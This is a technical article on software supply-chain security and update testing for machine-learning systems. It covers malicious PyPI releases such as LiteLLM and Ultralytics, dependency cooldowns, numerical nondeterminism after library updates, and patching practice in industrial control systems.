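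Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, and colleagues are developing a filter called MINT to reduce the number of reports that reach maintainers. It checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist in the project, and prepares a summary for a person to judge. A filter can remove invented reports, but valid ones still need someone who knows the code well enough to tell whether a patch is right. Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, wants companies that depend on these projects to contribute expertise and patches. He also favours placing security specialists within open-source communities.

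## Malicious releases delivered as updates

An update bot installs any new release published under a package's name. Anyone who gains control of that name can therefore put code on every system that updates the package automatically, without breaking into any of them. A new PyPI release is available worldwide within seconds of its upload (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package managers need to cool down*). Linux distributions usually have a maintainer review a new version before users get it.

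The attacker doesn't even need a bot. A requirement such as `litellm>=1.80` makes pip fetch the newest release whenever someone builds a fresh environment.

### Why scanners raise no alert at first

A malicious release has no entry in vulnerability databases on the day it appears, so a scanner that relies on them can't flag it. If the release is the newest version, it is usually also newer than the versions affected by known flaws, so it looks like the safest one to install.

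The delay before a record appears varies. Attackers published malicious versions of the gateway LiteLLM on 24 March 2026. Snyk published *Embedded Malicious Code Affecting litellm package* (2026) the same day and marked it as having no CVE number. By the next day there was also an OSV record, which Schaumann (2026) cited in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, a post to a security mailing list. According to Robert (2026), the NVD received a CVE record for a malicious release of the scanner Trivy four days after the release on 19 March. The maintainers of PyTorch Lightning, a training library, published an advisory about compromised releases on 30 April, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), the entry in the Python advisory database, dates from 29 June.

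PyPI has often removed a malicious release by the time a record of it appears, so the alert mainly helps to find systems that already installed it. This search can still fail because many build systems delete their environment after each job. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) therefore includes scripts that search old build logs for the malicious versions.

Victims also had to replace their passwords and keys, which most of the releases described here stole.

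### The PyTorch nightly builds of December 2022

PyTorch publishes test builds every night, and in 2022 these needed a package called torchtriton from PyTorch's own package site. Someone uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name. Because pip gave PyPI precedence, people who installed a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the PyPI package instead of PyTorch's.

The package collected files from the user's home directory, including SSH keys, which give access to other computers. According to PyTorch (2022), this happened only when a program explicitly loaded the package, and stable releases were unaffected. The developers switched to a new package name and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. Wiz's *PyTorch-nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) reports that the uploader later denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the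 data.

The inventory method relies on a name to identify a component, but here two packages had the same name. Nobody had broken into a PyTorch account.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

Between 4 and 7 December 2024, attackers released four versions of Ultralytics, a library that runs the YOLO image-recognition models, that mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers (8.3.41, 8.3.42, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46). The library had been downloaded almost 60 million times by then, according to Vumetric's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024). *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) reports that the malicious versions were available for more than 12 hours.

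The attack came in two rounds. In the first, the attackers tampered with stored files that the project's build system reused, so the official build process produced and published the malicious releases. In the second, they used an old PyPI upload token that the project had never revoked. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) distinguishes the rounds by the usual signed records of where PyPI's files came from, which only the first round left.

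### LiteLLM and Trivy, March 2026

LiteLLM 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, and 1.82.8 followed soon after. Both contained code that stole cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) records more than 119,000 downloads of the two releases. A user first reported the problem 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the releases 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM's own estimate of the time online is about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI blocked the releases.

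PyPI also estimated how many installations accept the newest version automatically. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. They downloaded the malicious versions about 780 times a minute (119,000 in 152 minutes), or 46% of that rate. This suggests that nearly half of installations had not pinned LiteLLM to a specific version, assuming traffic that morning was average. LiteLLM's official container image did pin its versions, and users of that image were unaffected.

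Several accounts trace the attack to Trivy, a vulnerability scanner and SBOM generator that Aqua Security maintains. The company's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that attackers obtained an access token in late February. Aqua Security replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, and on 19 March the attackers used those to publish a malicious Trivy 0.69.4. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a companion tool that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system. The malicious code stole secrets and then let the normal scan run, so users saw the output they expected. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) puts the exposure at about three hours for Trivy and 12 hours for the companion tool.

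LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. All build steps also shared one environment, which held long-lived credentials for publishing releases, according to *Security Townhall Updates* by Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM. Their "present understanding" was that a compromised Trivy had read those credentials.

The two attacks are very probably linked. The dates fit, and the malicious Trivy collected this kind of secret. PyPI, which worked with LiteLLM's maintainers, states the link as fact. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) also connects the attacks, based on its own investigation. If they are linked, LiteLLM published malware because it had automatically accepted a new version of its security scanner.

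### Later cases in 2026

Attackers compromised at least three more machine-learning packages that spring, including PyTorch Lightning, the inference server xinference, and mistralai, the Python package for Mistral's models. The compromised xinference releases were versions 2.6.0 to 2.6.2. *xinference PyPI Compromise, What to Do If You Installed It* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog linked this case to the group behind the LiteLLM attack, and that the group denied involvement. The malicious mistralai release, version 2.4.6, appeared on PyPI in May. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* (2026) notes that the project's repository contained no matching code change or build run.

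Attackers hit LiteLLM again on 21 October. According to the times in Cornelißen (2026), *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, version 1.107.0 was on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes, and malicious container images stayed up about an hour longer. This time the official images were affected, including the one labelled `latest`. A post on a Korean PyTorch forum, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), tells users to delete the malicious file before installing a clean version over it.

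Attackers were able to publish a malicious LiteLLM release, v1.107.0, because somebody had left a master key in a public repository in May. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the key led them to three GitHub access tokens. Arghire (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that they used stolen tokens both to submit the release and to approve it. An approval step offers little protection when the attacker also controls the approver's account.

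The most recent case is Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. Attackers published versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 on 17 November, and both were gone about 45 minutes after the first appeared. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* puts the package's usual downloads at 190,000 a month. At an even rate, that is about 200 in 45 minutes, far fewer than LiteLLM had in March.

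### What each defence would have stopped

A lockfile can contain the hash of every package file, and pip then refuses any file with a different hash. Rebuilding an environment from such a lockfile would have blocked every malicious release described here. PyPI points out that the output of `pip freeze` doesn't offer this protection, because it has no hashes. The attackers moved the version labels of Trivy's companion tool, so specifying a label didn't protect users, but specifying the hash of an exact code revision did.

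A lockfile protects against a malicious release only until somebody updates it. If a bot had proposed updating to LiteLLM 1.82.8 that morning, it would have written the malicious file's hash into the lockfile. The tests on the bot's pull request would also have run the new code, with access to any secrets on the test machine, before anyone decided whether to merge.

Trusted publishing replaces the long-lived upload token with a short-lived credential, which PyPI gives to a build process that the project has named in advance. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which repository and build process produced a file. An installer could refuse a release that lacks the expected attestation, but PyPI wrote in 2024 that tools did not yet do this.

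A waiting period keeps new releases out until they reach a certain age. The answers below are inferences from the causes of each attack.

| Release | Trusted publishing | Attestation check | Three-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | No, the attacker owned the PyPI name | Yes, if the installer expected PyTorch's build process | Only until about 28 December |
| Ultralytics, first round | No, the project already used it | No, the attestations were genuine | Yes |
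| Ultralytics, second round | Only if the project had revoked its old token | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March | Probably, as a stolen credential would have expired | Only if earlier releases had attestations | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October | No | No, the official process signed the release | Yes |

LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing after the March attack. *What we are changing after October 21* (Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) reports that LiteLLM's own release process still "built, signed and published" the malicious version in October. An attestation shows where a file came from, so it does not help when the attacker controls that source.

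### How long to wait

Waiting periods became common within about a year. Nesbitt lists support in pip, uv and Poetry, the main Python installers, and Dependabot now waits three days by default. Snyk's automatic upgrades wait 21 days, and users can't change that. In pip, a three-day wait takes two lines of configuration:

```text
[install]
uploaded-prior-to = P3D
```

A longer wait catches more malicious releases but leaves known flaws in place for longer. A simple model shows how to balance the two. Let *a* be the expected cost of known flaws for each day of delay, and *b* the expected cost of installing the new release at once, in case it is malicious. Suppose that people discover malicious releases at a steady rate *m* per day, so the chance that one is still undetected after *d* days is exp(−*md*). Then:

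```text
total cost = a·d + b·exp(−m·d)
slope      = a − b·m·exp(−m·d)
best wait:   d = ln(b·m/a) / m
```

The slope is how fast the total cost changes as the wait gets longer. At *d* = 0 it is *a* − *bm*. If *bm* is larger than *a*, the total cost falls at first, and the best wait is where the slope reaches zero. Otherwise every hour of delay adds to the cost, and it is best to install at once.

Suppose that one release in 10,000 is malicious and that installing it would cost $1 million, so *b* is $100. With *m* = 1, 37% of malicious releases remain undetected after one day and 5% after three days. The last column shows the results if a team waits 4.6 days for everything.

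| Daily cost of known flaws (*a*) | Best wait | Total cost at best wait | Total cost with a 4.6-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 4.6 days | $6 | $6 |
| $10 | 2.3 days | $33 | $47 |
| $50 | 17 hours | $85 | $231 |
| $200 | None | $100 | $922 |

The first row is like a routine update with few known flaws, where installing immediately would cost $100 instead of $6. The last row is like an urgent fix for a server open to the internet, where the standard wait costs nine times as much as installing immediately.

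Faster exploitation raises *a*, and each doubling of *a* shortens the best wait by ln(2)/*m*, or about 17 hours here. If *a* rose by half, in line with the recent fall in VulnCheck's median time to exploitation, the best wait would shorten by about ten hours. Public demonstration code could have a much larger effect.

The result also depends heavily on *m*, which nobody knows well. Nesbitt cites an analysis by William Woodruff in which eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week. If 20% of malicious releases survived for seven days, *m* would be about 0.23 and the best wait in the first row would be about 14 days. If they typically lasted two and a half hours, as LiteLLM's did in March, the best wait would be 17 hours. *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (Willison, 2025) also describes the usual window as a few hours. The three-day default lies between these two waits.

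### Objections to waiting

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that a package's age doesn't prove it is safe, because some malware stays hidden until it reaches a particular target. Sonatype sells security tools, but the point is sound, and the model can include it. If 20% of malicious releases escape detection however long people wait, the best wait in the first row falls only from 4.6 days to 4.4. But the total cost rises from $6 to $25, and more waiting can't reduce the added risk.

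Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that waiting works only because other people install first and get hacked. In the model, *m* would fall if everyone waited. The LiteLLM case partly supports this, since users sent PyPI 13 reports. But security researchers also scan new uploads without being victims. Three days after the LiteLLM attack, reports from a trusted group triggered an automatic block of malicious releases of telnyx, a package for a telephone service. The block came 3 hours 42 minutes after upload, longer than LiteLLM's took, so it isn't clear that researchers alone would be as fast.

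### An exception for urgent fixes

Dependabot and Renovate skip the waiting period for security updates by default, and pip users can set it to zero for a single installation. A malicious release presented as a security fix would also skip the wait. Dependabot reduces this risk by choosing the lowest fixed version, so it would normally pass over a malicious release that came out after the real fix. A person can also read the changes before accepting an urgent update, which takes less time than a three-day wait.

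After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to stay on a safe version such as 1.82.6. That version later proved to have an accidental flaw, CVE-2026-42208. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) reports that version 1.83.7 fixed it. Users who followed the advice avoided the malicious releases but later needed to update promptly.

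## How a library update can change a model's output

Even a genuine update can change a model's answers without changing its weights, because the output also depends on the software that prepares the input and the software that does arithmetic with the weights.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Many models run on 16-bit floating-point numbers, which have room for only a few significant digits. In the common FP16 format, the only whole numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are the even ones. A computer that adds 1 to 2,048 therefore has to round the result, and the standard rule takes it back to 2,048. The order of addition then affects the total:

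```text
(2048 + 1) + 1  =  2048 + 1  =  2048
2048 + (1 + 1)  =  2048 + 2  =  2050
```

A model's output comes from a very large number of sums. The kernel determines how a GPU splits a long sum into parts and combines them. If an update brings a faster kernel that splits the sum differently, the total can change slightly, even though neither version has a bug. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) states that identical results aren't guaranteed across releases, or even across individual commits.

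Real differences are usually much smaller than in this example. According to the same page, GPUs typically keep the running total of a 16-bit matrix multiplication in 32 bits, which can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216. Some newer GPUs round a few of the partial totals to 16 bits to save time.

A small difference matters when it moves a result across a threshold. If a monitoring program raises an alarm for any score over 2,049, the first sum above triggers no alarm and the second triggers one. A small difference can also change a classifier's answer when two categories have almost equal scores.

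A language model makes such a choice for every token. At a temperature of zero, a setting that turns off deliberate randomness, it always picks the most probable one. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, compared two answers that one model gave to the same question on different computer setups. The answers matched up to a point where the model had to choose between "know" and "have":

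| Next word | Probability in the first answer | Probability in the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |

The model chose "know" in the first answer and "have" in the second, by a margin of 0.01 percentage points. Each later word depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the two answers could be quite different.

### Changed defaults

Rounding is often the smallest of the changes in an update. Take the server that had to move from vLLM 0.7.3 to 0.8.0 because of the PyTorch flaw. Version 0.8.0 also fixed a critical flaw in vLLM itself. OSV's *CVE-2025-29783* (2025) explains that attackers could run code on servers that used Mooncake, a system for sharing intermediate results between machines. The fix was one of 523 commits in the release, and the release notes from vLLM list several others that could affect answers:

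| Change in vLLM 0.8.0 | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| A new engine by default | Sums run in a different order |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature, now come from the model's publisher | Different answers for anyone who hadn't chosen their own settings |
| No default random seed | Answers that used to repeat exactly may vary |
| PyTorch 2.6 and CUDA 12.4 | New kernels |

An operator who doesn't use Mooncake doesn't benefit from that fix but still receives all four changes. The second change can have a large effect. The publisher's settings for Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, let it choose only the most probable token at each step, so after the update, raising the temperature no longer made its answers more varied.

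The new engine also handles prompts differently. Red Hat (2025) reports that the engine always processes long prompts in pieces and, by default, reuses earlier work on prompts that begin the same way. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that both can change the order in which numbers are added.

Later vLLM releases have changed just as much at once. Version 0.20.0 included 752 commits and moved to CUDA 13.0, PyTorch 2.11 and a new major version of the Transformers library, according to vLLM.

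### Image resizing and tokenisers

An image classifier usually shrinks each picture to a fixed size before classifying it. PyTorch's torchvision library can smooth the picture during shrinking, a step called antialiasing. Without it, shrinking a picture to a quarter of its width with the common bilinear method uses only two of every four pixels in a row. A crack one pixel wide may fall on the unused pixels and disappear, whereas antialiasing would keep it as a faint grey line.

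Torchvision 0.17 turned antialiasing on by default for images stored as PyTorch arrays, according to Safety CLI's copy of the release notes. That is the torchvision release for PyTorch 2.2, and OSV's *CVE-2024-31583* (2024) lists 2.2.0 as the first PyTorch version without a certain memory flaw. A team that updated PyTorch to remove the flaw would normally have updated torchvision too, and its classifier would have received slightly different images. The new default is probably better for most models, but a model trained on images without antialiasing could do worse with it. Pillow images were unaffected because torchvision had always antialiased them.

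A tokeniser prepares text for a model by splitting it into tokens and giving each one a number. If an update changes how the tokeniser treats spaces, "pump 12" might become three tokens instead of two. The model then receives different numbers for the same text, including combinations that may have been rare in its training data.

### Precision, compilers and hardware

Developers also change how precisely a library calculates. Recent NVIDIA chips have a fast mode called TF32, which uses only the first 10 bits after the leading digit of each number. An older edition of PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* describes how PyTorch 1.11 used TF32 for matrix multiplication unless the user turned it off. In version 1.12 it was off by default, so the same program became slower and more precise after the update.

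Hardware can also affect a model's output. AMD's MI300 chips round down when they add numbers in TF32, while NVIDIA's round to the nearest value, so AMD's results are very slightly too low on average.

A library update can change a model's quantisation without altering the weights file. vLLM has a setting that uses 8-bit numbers for the attention cache, where a model keeps intermediate results about the text so far. An update that made this setting the default would affect every answer.

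Compilers, which translate a program into instructions for a particular chip, can introduce outright errors. In August 2025, Anthropic deployed new code for choosing tokens on Google's TPU chips. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the code removed an old workaround, which exposed a bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chip processed together). Its behavior could also change when engineers turned on debugging tools.

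Anthropic's benchmarks didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. A trial with a small group of users didn't reveal it either. Anthropic began undoing the change on 4 September, after users had complained. The change was to Anthropic's own code, not a library, but updating a compiler or an inference server could expose a similar bug.

### How much answers vary without an update

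The same server can give different answers to the same question on the same day, so a different answer after an update doesn't prove that the update caused the change.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

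The company showed that such variation in language models comes mostly from changes in batch size, not from GPUs finishing parallel work in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had believed. When it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was identical every time. On a server, however, the batch size changes with the number of people using it, and kernels split their sums differently for different batch sizes. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

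The company then wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process 1,000 requests in a separate test with a smaller model.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) brought this work to the inference server SGLang later the same month. Answers could still change with the number of GPUs sharing a model, a problem that *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses. In November 2026, a post from vLLM described matching training and serving kernels bit for bit.

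These methods make an update easier to test. If each software version always gives the same output for the same input on the same hardware, any difference between the two versions' outputs comes from the update. The methods don't ensure that different versions give the same output. Thinking Machines Lab notes that another version of PyTorch, or another GPU, may give a different result.

A fixed random seed isn't enough to keep a model's output the same after a library update. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, a seed controls the deliberate randomness in choosing tokens but doesn't affect batch sizes or rounding.

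### Experiments across hardware and software

Yuan and colleagues ran four models on five sets of mathematics and programming problems, all at a temperature of zero. They used 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One 7-billion-weight reasoning model answered a set of 500 mathematics problems. More than 90% of its answers differed between setups when it used BF16, another 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% when it used 32-bit numbers.

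The same model's accuracy on a set of 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups. Each problem in that set is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers can shift the score that much. On the 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used a much larger test of 25,282 questions. They ran Llama 3.1 8B once with vLLM on eight GPUs, then reran it, changing one thing at a time. The last column below shows how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

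| Change from the first run | Accuracy | Scores that changed |
|---|---|---|
| None (first run) | 42.43% | |
| Same command again | 42.45% | 1.31% |
| Transformers library instead of vLLM | 42.51% | 2.76% |
| One GPU instead of eight | 42.45% | 2.40% |
| A100 GPUs instead of H100 | 42.58% | 2.73% |
| 8-bit version of the model | 42.48% | 8.71% |
| 8-bit attention cache, original weights | 41.65% | 9.03% |
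| 4-bit weights | 40.70% | 12.63% |

Rerunning the same command changed about 330 scores, which is the ordinary variation. Changing the software or the hardware roughly doubled that number, so it had an effect beyond ordinary variation, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

The settings in the two 8-bit rows changed almost the same number of scores, but only the second setting reduced accuracy. If that setting did no harm, a loss this large would occur by chance about once in 59,000 tests.

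Kübler and colleagues also found a probable bug in vLLM. A 4-bit version of a larger model scored 17.7% in vLLM, compared with 57.2% for the original. The score dropped much less when they spot-checked the same 4-bit file with the Transformers library.

Neither experiment compared successive releases of one library, which would give the most direct evidence about updates. Older studies compared different frameworks and found some larger differences. *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019) describes a model that labelled an image "0" in TensorFlow and "8" after conversion to another framework. *Deep Learning Library Testing* (2024) cites work in which up to 72% of labels differed between frameworks. It attributes this to the conversion changing the model's weights, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary updates.

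### Testing with fixed inputs and tolerances

The simplest test keeps a set of reference inputs and the old version's outputs for them. After an update, a program runs the new version on the same inputs and compares the results. Exact equality is usually too strict, so the comparison needs a tolerance, such as:

```text
pass if |new − old| ≤ 0.001 + 0.01 × |old|
```

If the old score was 2.00, the tolerance allows the new one to differ by up to 0.021. A sensible tolerance is slightly more than the largest difference found by running the old version several times with different batch sizes. Thinking Machines Lab criticises loosening the tolerance whenever a test fails, since a real bug may have caused the failure.

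The test should run the reference inputs through the whole system, starting with the original image or text. If the team stored images that were already resized, the test would miss a change like the one in torchvision. The test should also check the final decision, because a score can change by less than the tolerance and still cross an alarm threshold.

### Comparing two versions on the same cases

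Tolerances don't work for generated text, because one changed token can alter everything that follows. A team can instead mark each answer right or wrong and compare the versions case by case. McNemar's test uses only the cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the update didn't change accuracy, these cases should be as likely to favour the old version as the new one.

*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) has an example with two pairs of models, each tested on 10,000 cases. Here the better model in each pair plays the part of the old version:

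| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the old version | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of the new version | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Only the old version right | 11 | 25 |
| Only the new version right | 1 | 15 |
| Chance of a result this bad if the update is harmless | 0.3% | 7.7% |

The last row gives the chance of at least 11 heads in 12 tosses of a fair coin for the first pair, and at least 25 in 40 for the second. Accuracy fell by the same amount in both pairs, but the first result is much stronger evidence of harm.

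A team that tests many updates can save time by leaving out cases that never change, since they add nothing to this test. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times, with some randomness, on 12,032 questions and removed those it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the set nearly in half, but the remaining questions still contained 86% and 89% of the scores that changed in two later comparisons.

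The test can't prove that an update is harmless. With few differing cases, even a real loss may look like chance.

### Running the new version alongside the old

A team can also send a copy of each live request to the new version while users still receive the old version's answers. This tests inputs that the reference set left out. If the new version gets the same traffic, it also runs with realistic batch sizes, which a test that sends one request at a time would miss.

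Running the old and new versions side by side needs roughly twice the computing power during the trial, and someone has to judge the answers that differ. It also works badly for a system that takes actions, because the old version's actions change what happens next. The old version keeps its security flaw throughout the trial, so an urgent fix requires either a short trial or some other protection for the server.

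### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a team wants to show that the new version fails in fewer than one case in a thousand. If the true rate were exactly one in a thousand, each case would have a 99.9% chance of success, and *n* independent cases would all succeed with probability 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that probability has to be 5% or less:

```text
0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995
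```

So the team needs about 3,000 cases with no failures. Allowing one failure raises this to about 4,740 cases, and the team has to decide which to use before the test. If it instead adds cases after each failure until the result looks good enough, the stated confidence will be wrong.

The cases also have to be independent and typical of real use. Three thousand frames from one video are closer to one case than to three thousand, because neighbouring frames are almost the same. The shortened question set of Kübler and colleagues isn't typical of real use, because it deliberately leaves out the easy questions.

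The team also has to define a failure carefully. If it counted every changed score, a model like the one in the table above would fail about 39 times in 3,000 cases even when nothing in the system had changed. It is better to count only answers that would cause harm, such as a missed fault.

### What average accuracy hides

Here is an invented model that checks 10,000 pump recordings, of which 100 contain a fault:

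| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Faults missed | 10 | 30 |
| False alarms | 60 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 99.3% | 99.5% |

The update improved accuracy but tripled the number of missed faults. McNemar's test on all the cases would not have revealed this increase. The team would have to test the recordings with faults separately, and it would need about 3,000 of them to show that the model misses fewer than one fault in a thousand.

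An average can also hide a loss on one type of task. The 8-bit attention cache slightly improved the model's score on one of Kübler and colleagues' benchmarks but lowered it on three large ones. Accuracy doesn't measure answer length either. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, a reasoning model's answers to the competition problems varied in length across setups with a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens, enough to make some requests much slower and more expensive.

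### The case that most updates are harmless

Most security updates probably don't change a model's output in any way that matters. Many of them, like the one for urllib3, don't affect the model's arithmetic or its input, and a backport is even less likely to affect either.

Even when an update changes the arithmetic, the effect is usually small. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that rounding differences usually don't change which token is most probable. When the token changes, the new answer may be just as good, as with "Queens, New York" and "New York City". The best evidence is in the first part of Kübler and colleagues' table, where replacing vLLM with the Transformers library, a bigger change than most updates, caused no measurable loss of accuracy.

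That evidence comes from one model and a general test, and the standard error was about 0.1 percentage points, so a very small loss could have gone unnoticed. It also covers only changes that should make no difference in exact arithmetic, which excludes compiler bugs and new defaults for sampling or image resizing.

A team can focus most of its testing on updates to the inference server, the framework, the GPU libraries and any software that prepares the input. Release notes list many changed defaults, but not new bugs. For a library that only fetches files, checking that the program still works is usually enough, unless formal revalidation rules require more.

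## Automatic updates in safety-relevant industrial systems

Operational technology (OT) means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as production-line controllers and building fire alarms. Some run machine-learning models that predict when a generator will need repair or detect people who come too close to a machine. Update bots suit software that somebody can restart at any time and where a bad release wastes a few hours' work, but in a factory a restart can stop production and a bad release can injure someone.

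### How industrial computers differ from office computers

Many industrial processes run continuously. According to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), operators often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead, and rebooting a component may be unacceptable. Equipment typically stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers, so some of it runs on operating systems that no longer receive patches.

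Industrial systems often depend for support on a single supplier, which has tested one combination of hardware and software. A plant that installs other software without the supplier's approval can lose that support. If an inference server came in a supplier's cabinet, the plant's staff may not be free to update PyTorch on it, even when a scanner has found a flaw and a fixed release exists.

Timing also matters more than it does for a web page, because a late command to a valve or a brake may be useless. Even a security scan can cause trouble if it sends unexpected queries to an old controller, so NIST advises testing scans before using them on a live system. In a survey by the security training company SANS, 47% of industrial teams relied on passive monitoring, listening to network traffic without sending any, to find flaws.

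Industrial security has to put people's safety first, whereas office security mostly protects data. NIST says that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable", and this rule applies to security patches too.

### How an industrial patch gets installed

The international standards body for electrical technology describes the usual process in IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2015), also known as IEC TR 62443-2-3. A patch passes through a series of states, first at the supplier and then at the plant:

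| State | Meaning | Who manages it |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Someone has published the patch, but nobody has tested it with the control system | Supplier and plant owner |
| In test | The supplier is testing it | Supplier |
| Approved | It passed the supplier's tests | Supplier |
| Released | Customers may use it | Supplier and plant owner |
| In internal test | The plant owner is testing it | Plant owner |
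| Authorized | It meets the owner's standards | Plant owner |
| Effective | The owner has posted it for use | Plant owner |
| Installed | It is on the machine | Plant owner |

A patch can also be rejected because it failed a test or doesn't apply. Dependabot, by comparison, proposes a change within hours of a patch becoming available, with only the project's own tests in between.

The plant owner needs an inventory of every device that can receive updates, with its installed version, and should refresh it at least once a quarter. The owner should test patches on a setup that closely matches the real installation. Staff then back up the system, install the patch, test again before returning the machine to its operators, and document the change. NIST adds that plants should consider keeping automated OT patching separate from that of office computers, so that a rule written for laptops can't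 restart a production line.

Most plants install patches during maintenance they had already planned. IEC notes that these windows may come quarterly, yearly or even less often, and that some critical systems have none. If a patch can appear at any point in the cycle, the average delay is the preparation time plus half the interval between windows. With an assumed 30 days of testing and preparation:

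```text
quarterly windows:  30 +  91/2  ≈  76 days
yearly windows:     30 + 365/2  ≈ 213 days
```

Halving the preparation time would save 15 days in either case, which is a fifth of the delay for the quarterly plant but only 7% for the yearly one. A plant with yearly windows would gain far more from a second window each year than from faster testing. VulnCheck's recent median time from publication to exploitation is 80 days, so about half of the flaws that attackers exploit are attacked before the quarterly plant has typically patched them.

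Measured delays are also long. In *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (2017), Brandon Wang and colleagues tracked more than 100,000 industrial devices visible on the internet. Fewer than 30% had moved to a fixed version within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure. These devices may have unusually careless owners, so well-run plants could do better. The researchers also couldn't tell whether an owner had blocked the attack some other way. In the SANS survey, only 34% of teams said they applied supplier-validated patches on a schedule they had tested in advance.

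### Compensating controls

A compensating control blocks an attack while the flaw remains. The operator might close a network port, turn off the flawed feature or put a firewall between the machine and the rest of the plant. With "virtual patching", a network device detects traffic that would exploit a particular flaw and drops it before it reaches the machine. JFrog recommended a compensating control when it advised LMCache users to restrict who could reach the server's port.

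Measures such as firewalls and virtual patches are quick to apply, usually easy to reverse, and leave the supplier's tested software unchanged. However, they protect only the routes someone anticipated. A firewall doesn't stop an attack from a USB stick or from a maintenance laptop that it allows through. A virtual patch that detects one form of an attack may miss another, and it can't inspect encrypted traffic without the keys.

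Controls that block software changes depend on people keeping them in place. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block changes to their program, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. The attackers installed their malware, known as Triton, and the plant shut down when a controller detected a fault. When a technician must switch off a control for maintenance, someone needs to check afterwards that it is back on.

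Compensating controls can also have side effects. NIST warns that an added encryption device can disturb network traffic, and that an old controller may lack the memory for extra security software. A firewall that delays a stop signal would be worse than the flaw it guards against. Compensating controls therefore need testing too, though the test is usually much shorter than for a new software version.

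### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a file of new detection rules to Windows computers running Falcon, its software that watches for signs of attack. One rule referred to a 21st input value, but Falcon supplied only 20, so Falcon tried to read invalid memory and crashed. Because Falcon runs in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, Windows crashed too.

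CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the file had disabled about 8.5 million computers, Microsoft estimated. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

CrowdStrike's faulty file passed an automated check that had a bug, and the company then sent it to everyone at once. In a staged rollout, a small share of machines gets an update first, and the rest get it only if those keep working. If the first stage had been 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the fault was obvious enough to stop the release there. CrowdStrike later introduced staged rollouts for these files.

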